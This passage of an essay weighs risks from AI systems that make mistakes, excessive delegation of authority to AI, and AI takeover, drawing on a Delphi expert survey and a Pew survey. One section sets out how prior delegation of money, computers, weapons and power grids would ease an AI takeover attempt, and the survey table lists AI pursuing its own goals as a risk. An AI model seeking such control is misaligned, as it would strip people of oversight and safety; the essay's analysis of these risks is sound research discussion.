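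A third group worries that people will give too much authority to systems that still make serious mistakes. Saeri, Graham and colleagues collected experts' comments on 24 risks for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). One expert wrote that because generative AI is nearly accurate, people gradually lose their suspicion and trust it with everything, though it can still make very large errors. Another pointed to lawyers who had filed court documents containing material that AI had made up.

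This group can point to harm that has already happened. Robodebt did its damage through a bad rule that officials kept applying, without any superhuman machine. This group thinks the first claim is backwards, because the worst damage comes from believing that machines decide better than people when they don't.

Better systems make fewer errors per decision, but people may give them many more decisions to make. A system that makes a million decisions and gets 95% of them right makes 50,000 mistakes. A later version that gets 99.9% right but makes a billion decisions makes a million mistakes. Incompetent systems may therefore be the larger danger now, even if highly competent ones become the larger danger later. In both cases, the harm depends largely on how much authority people hand over and whether they can take it back.

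### How one danger can lead to another

An AI system attempting a takeover would have to gain access to money, computers, factories and weapons. If institutions had already put such systems in charge of these things, much of that access would be in place. If a takeover required five independent steps, each with a 50% chance of success, the attempt would succeed about 3% of the time. If delegation had already completed three of the steps, it would succeed 25% of the time.

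Delegation could also make misuse and coups more destructive. An attacker who took over a program that only advised an electricity company would still have to deceive the company's engineers, but one who took over a program that ran the grid could cut off the power directly.

The dangers therefore overlap, so one cannot simply rank them. A takeover that succeeds because governments had handed their armies to AI is a case of both takeover and excessive delegation. If someone estimates a 3% chance of takeover but thinks two thirds of that chance depends on prior delegation, preventing the delegation would reduce the chance to 1%. People who mainly fear a takeover thus have a reason to limit delegation, even if they reject the seventh claim.

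Limiting delegation could also increase some risks. A cyberattack run by AI might move too quickly for human defenders, so a company that required a person to approve every response could be easier to attack.

### What 272 experts estimated

Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see other participants' anonymous answers and reasons, and can then revise their estimates. They recruited 272 AI experts from 37 countries and ran three rounds between September and November 2025. Of these experts, 214 completed the three rounds. One of the 24 risks in the study was loss of human agency and autonomy, defined to include people delegating key decisions to AI. Experts estimated harm only for risks they said they knew about, and 127 claimed expertise in this one.

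For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the following five years. The highest level, catastrophic, included more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or comparable harm to things like democracy and human rights. They made these estimates for two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and organisations add no new measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks.

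The table gives the average chance of catastrophic harm by 2030. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reported the business-as-usual figure for environmental harm.

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 11% |
| Environmental harm | 17% | 12% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | about 17% | 9% |
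| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 5–10% |
| Loss of human agency | over 5% | 5–10% |

The experts considered loss of human agency less likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030, if mitigations are in place, than misuse for weapons and cyberattacks. It was also not among the five risks they rated most severe on average under business as usual. This is evidence against the seventh claim if "larger" means more likely to cause enormous harm within five years. Power centralization, which is closer to the argument's sixth claim, ranked much higher.

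The study offers mixed evidence about incompetent systems. False information, which covers AI that misleads people inadvertently, ranked among the five most severe risks. Overreliance and unsafe use ranked only 20th in severity, but eighth when all the experts chose the three risks that concerned them most.

The choice of measure also affected the order of risks near the top. Competitive dynamics, a race that leads developers to release unsafe systems, had a slightly higher average severity than power centralization but a lower chance of catastrophe. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* explains that the average treats the five levels as the numbers 1 to 5. Moving from negligible to minor harm therefore counts as much as moving from severe to catastrophic.

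The scale is particularly unsuited to comparing a gradual loss of control with extinction, because it puts a million deaths and an existential threat to humanity at the same level and has no separate category for losing control. One expert complained that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each lost their jobs for a year, the damage would count as catastrophic even in a future that was good overall. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may find it easier to imagine catastrophic security failures than gradual social change, which could affect the ranking.

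### What surveys can establish

In the summer of 2022, before chatbots became widespread, Pew Research Center asked technology experts whether AI systems in 2035 would let people easily control most of the technology-aided decisions relevant to their lives. Of the 540 who answered, 56% said no and 44% said yes. They weren't a random sample of experts, so the small majority is weak evidence of expert opinion as a whole.

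The essays are more informative than the vote. Cascio expected that people in 2035 would most commonly believe they controlled important decisions when they didn't, because AI systems would limit their options. This is the agenda control that Moon and Boudreaux later described. Raymond Perrault, a computer scientist at SRI International, thought keeping human control mattered more where AI was more likely to be wrong and its mistakes would be more serious. He couldn't see life-and-death medical decisions ever becoming fully automated.

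Surveys can show which dangers experts worry about, where they disagree, what reasons they give and which policies they support. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a recent survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. A researcher could hold that view out of fear of a takeover, misuse or excessive delegation, so the result isn't evidence that any one of these dangers is larger than the others.

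Surveys can't establish how likely an unprecedented event is. Forecasters can check their calibration on elections because elections happen often, but nobody has a record of predicting permanent losses of human control. Saeri and colleagues also note that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do, and that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried about it. Discussion among experts can correct misunderstandings, but it can't show how well they predict such events.

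The five-year limit is also a problem when estimating a danger that develops slowly. One of the Delphi experts chose loss of human agency as a top concern partly because people were likely to neglect it, and thought the best chances to prevent the worst outcomes might all come within those five years. If so, people could make decisions before 2030 that cause them to lose control, while most of the harm would come later and fall outside the study's estimates.
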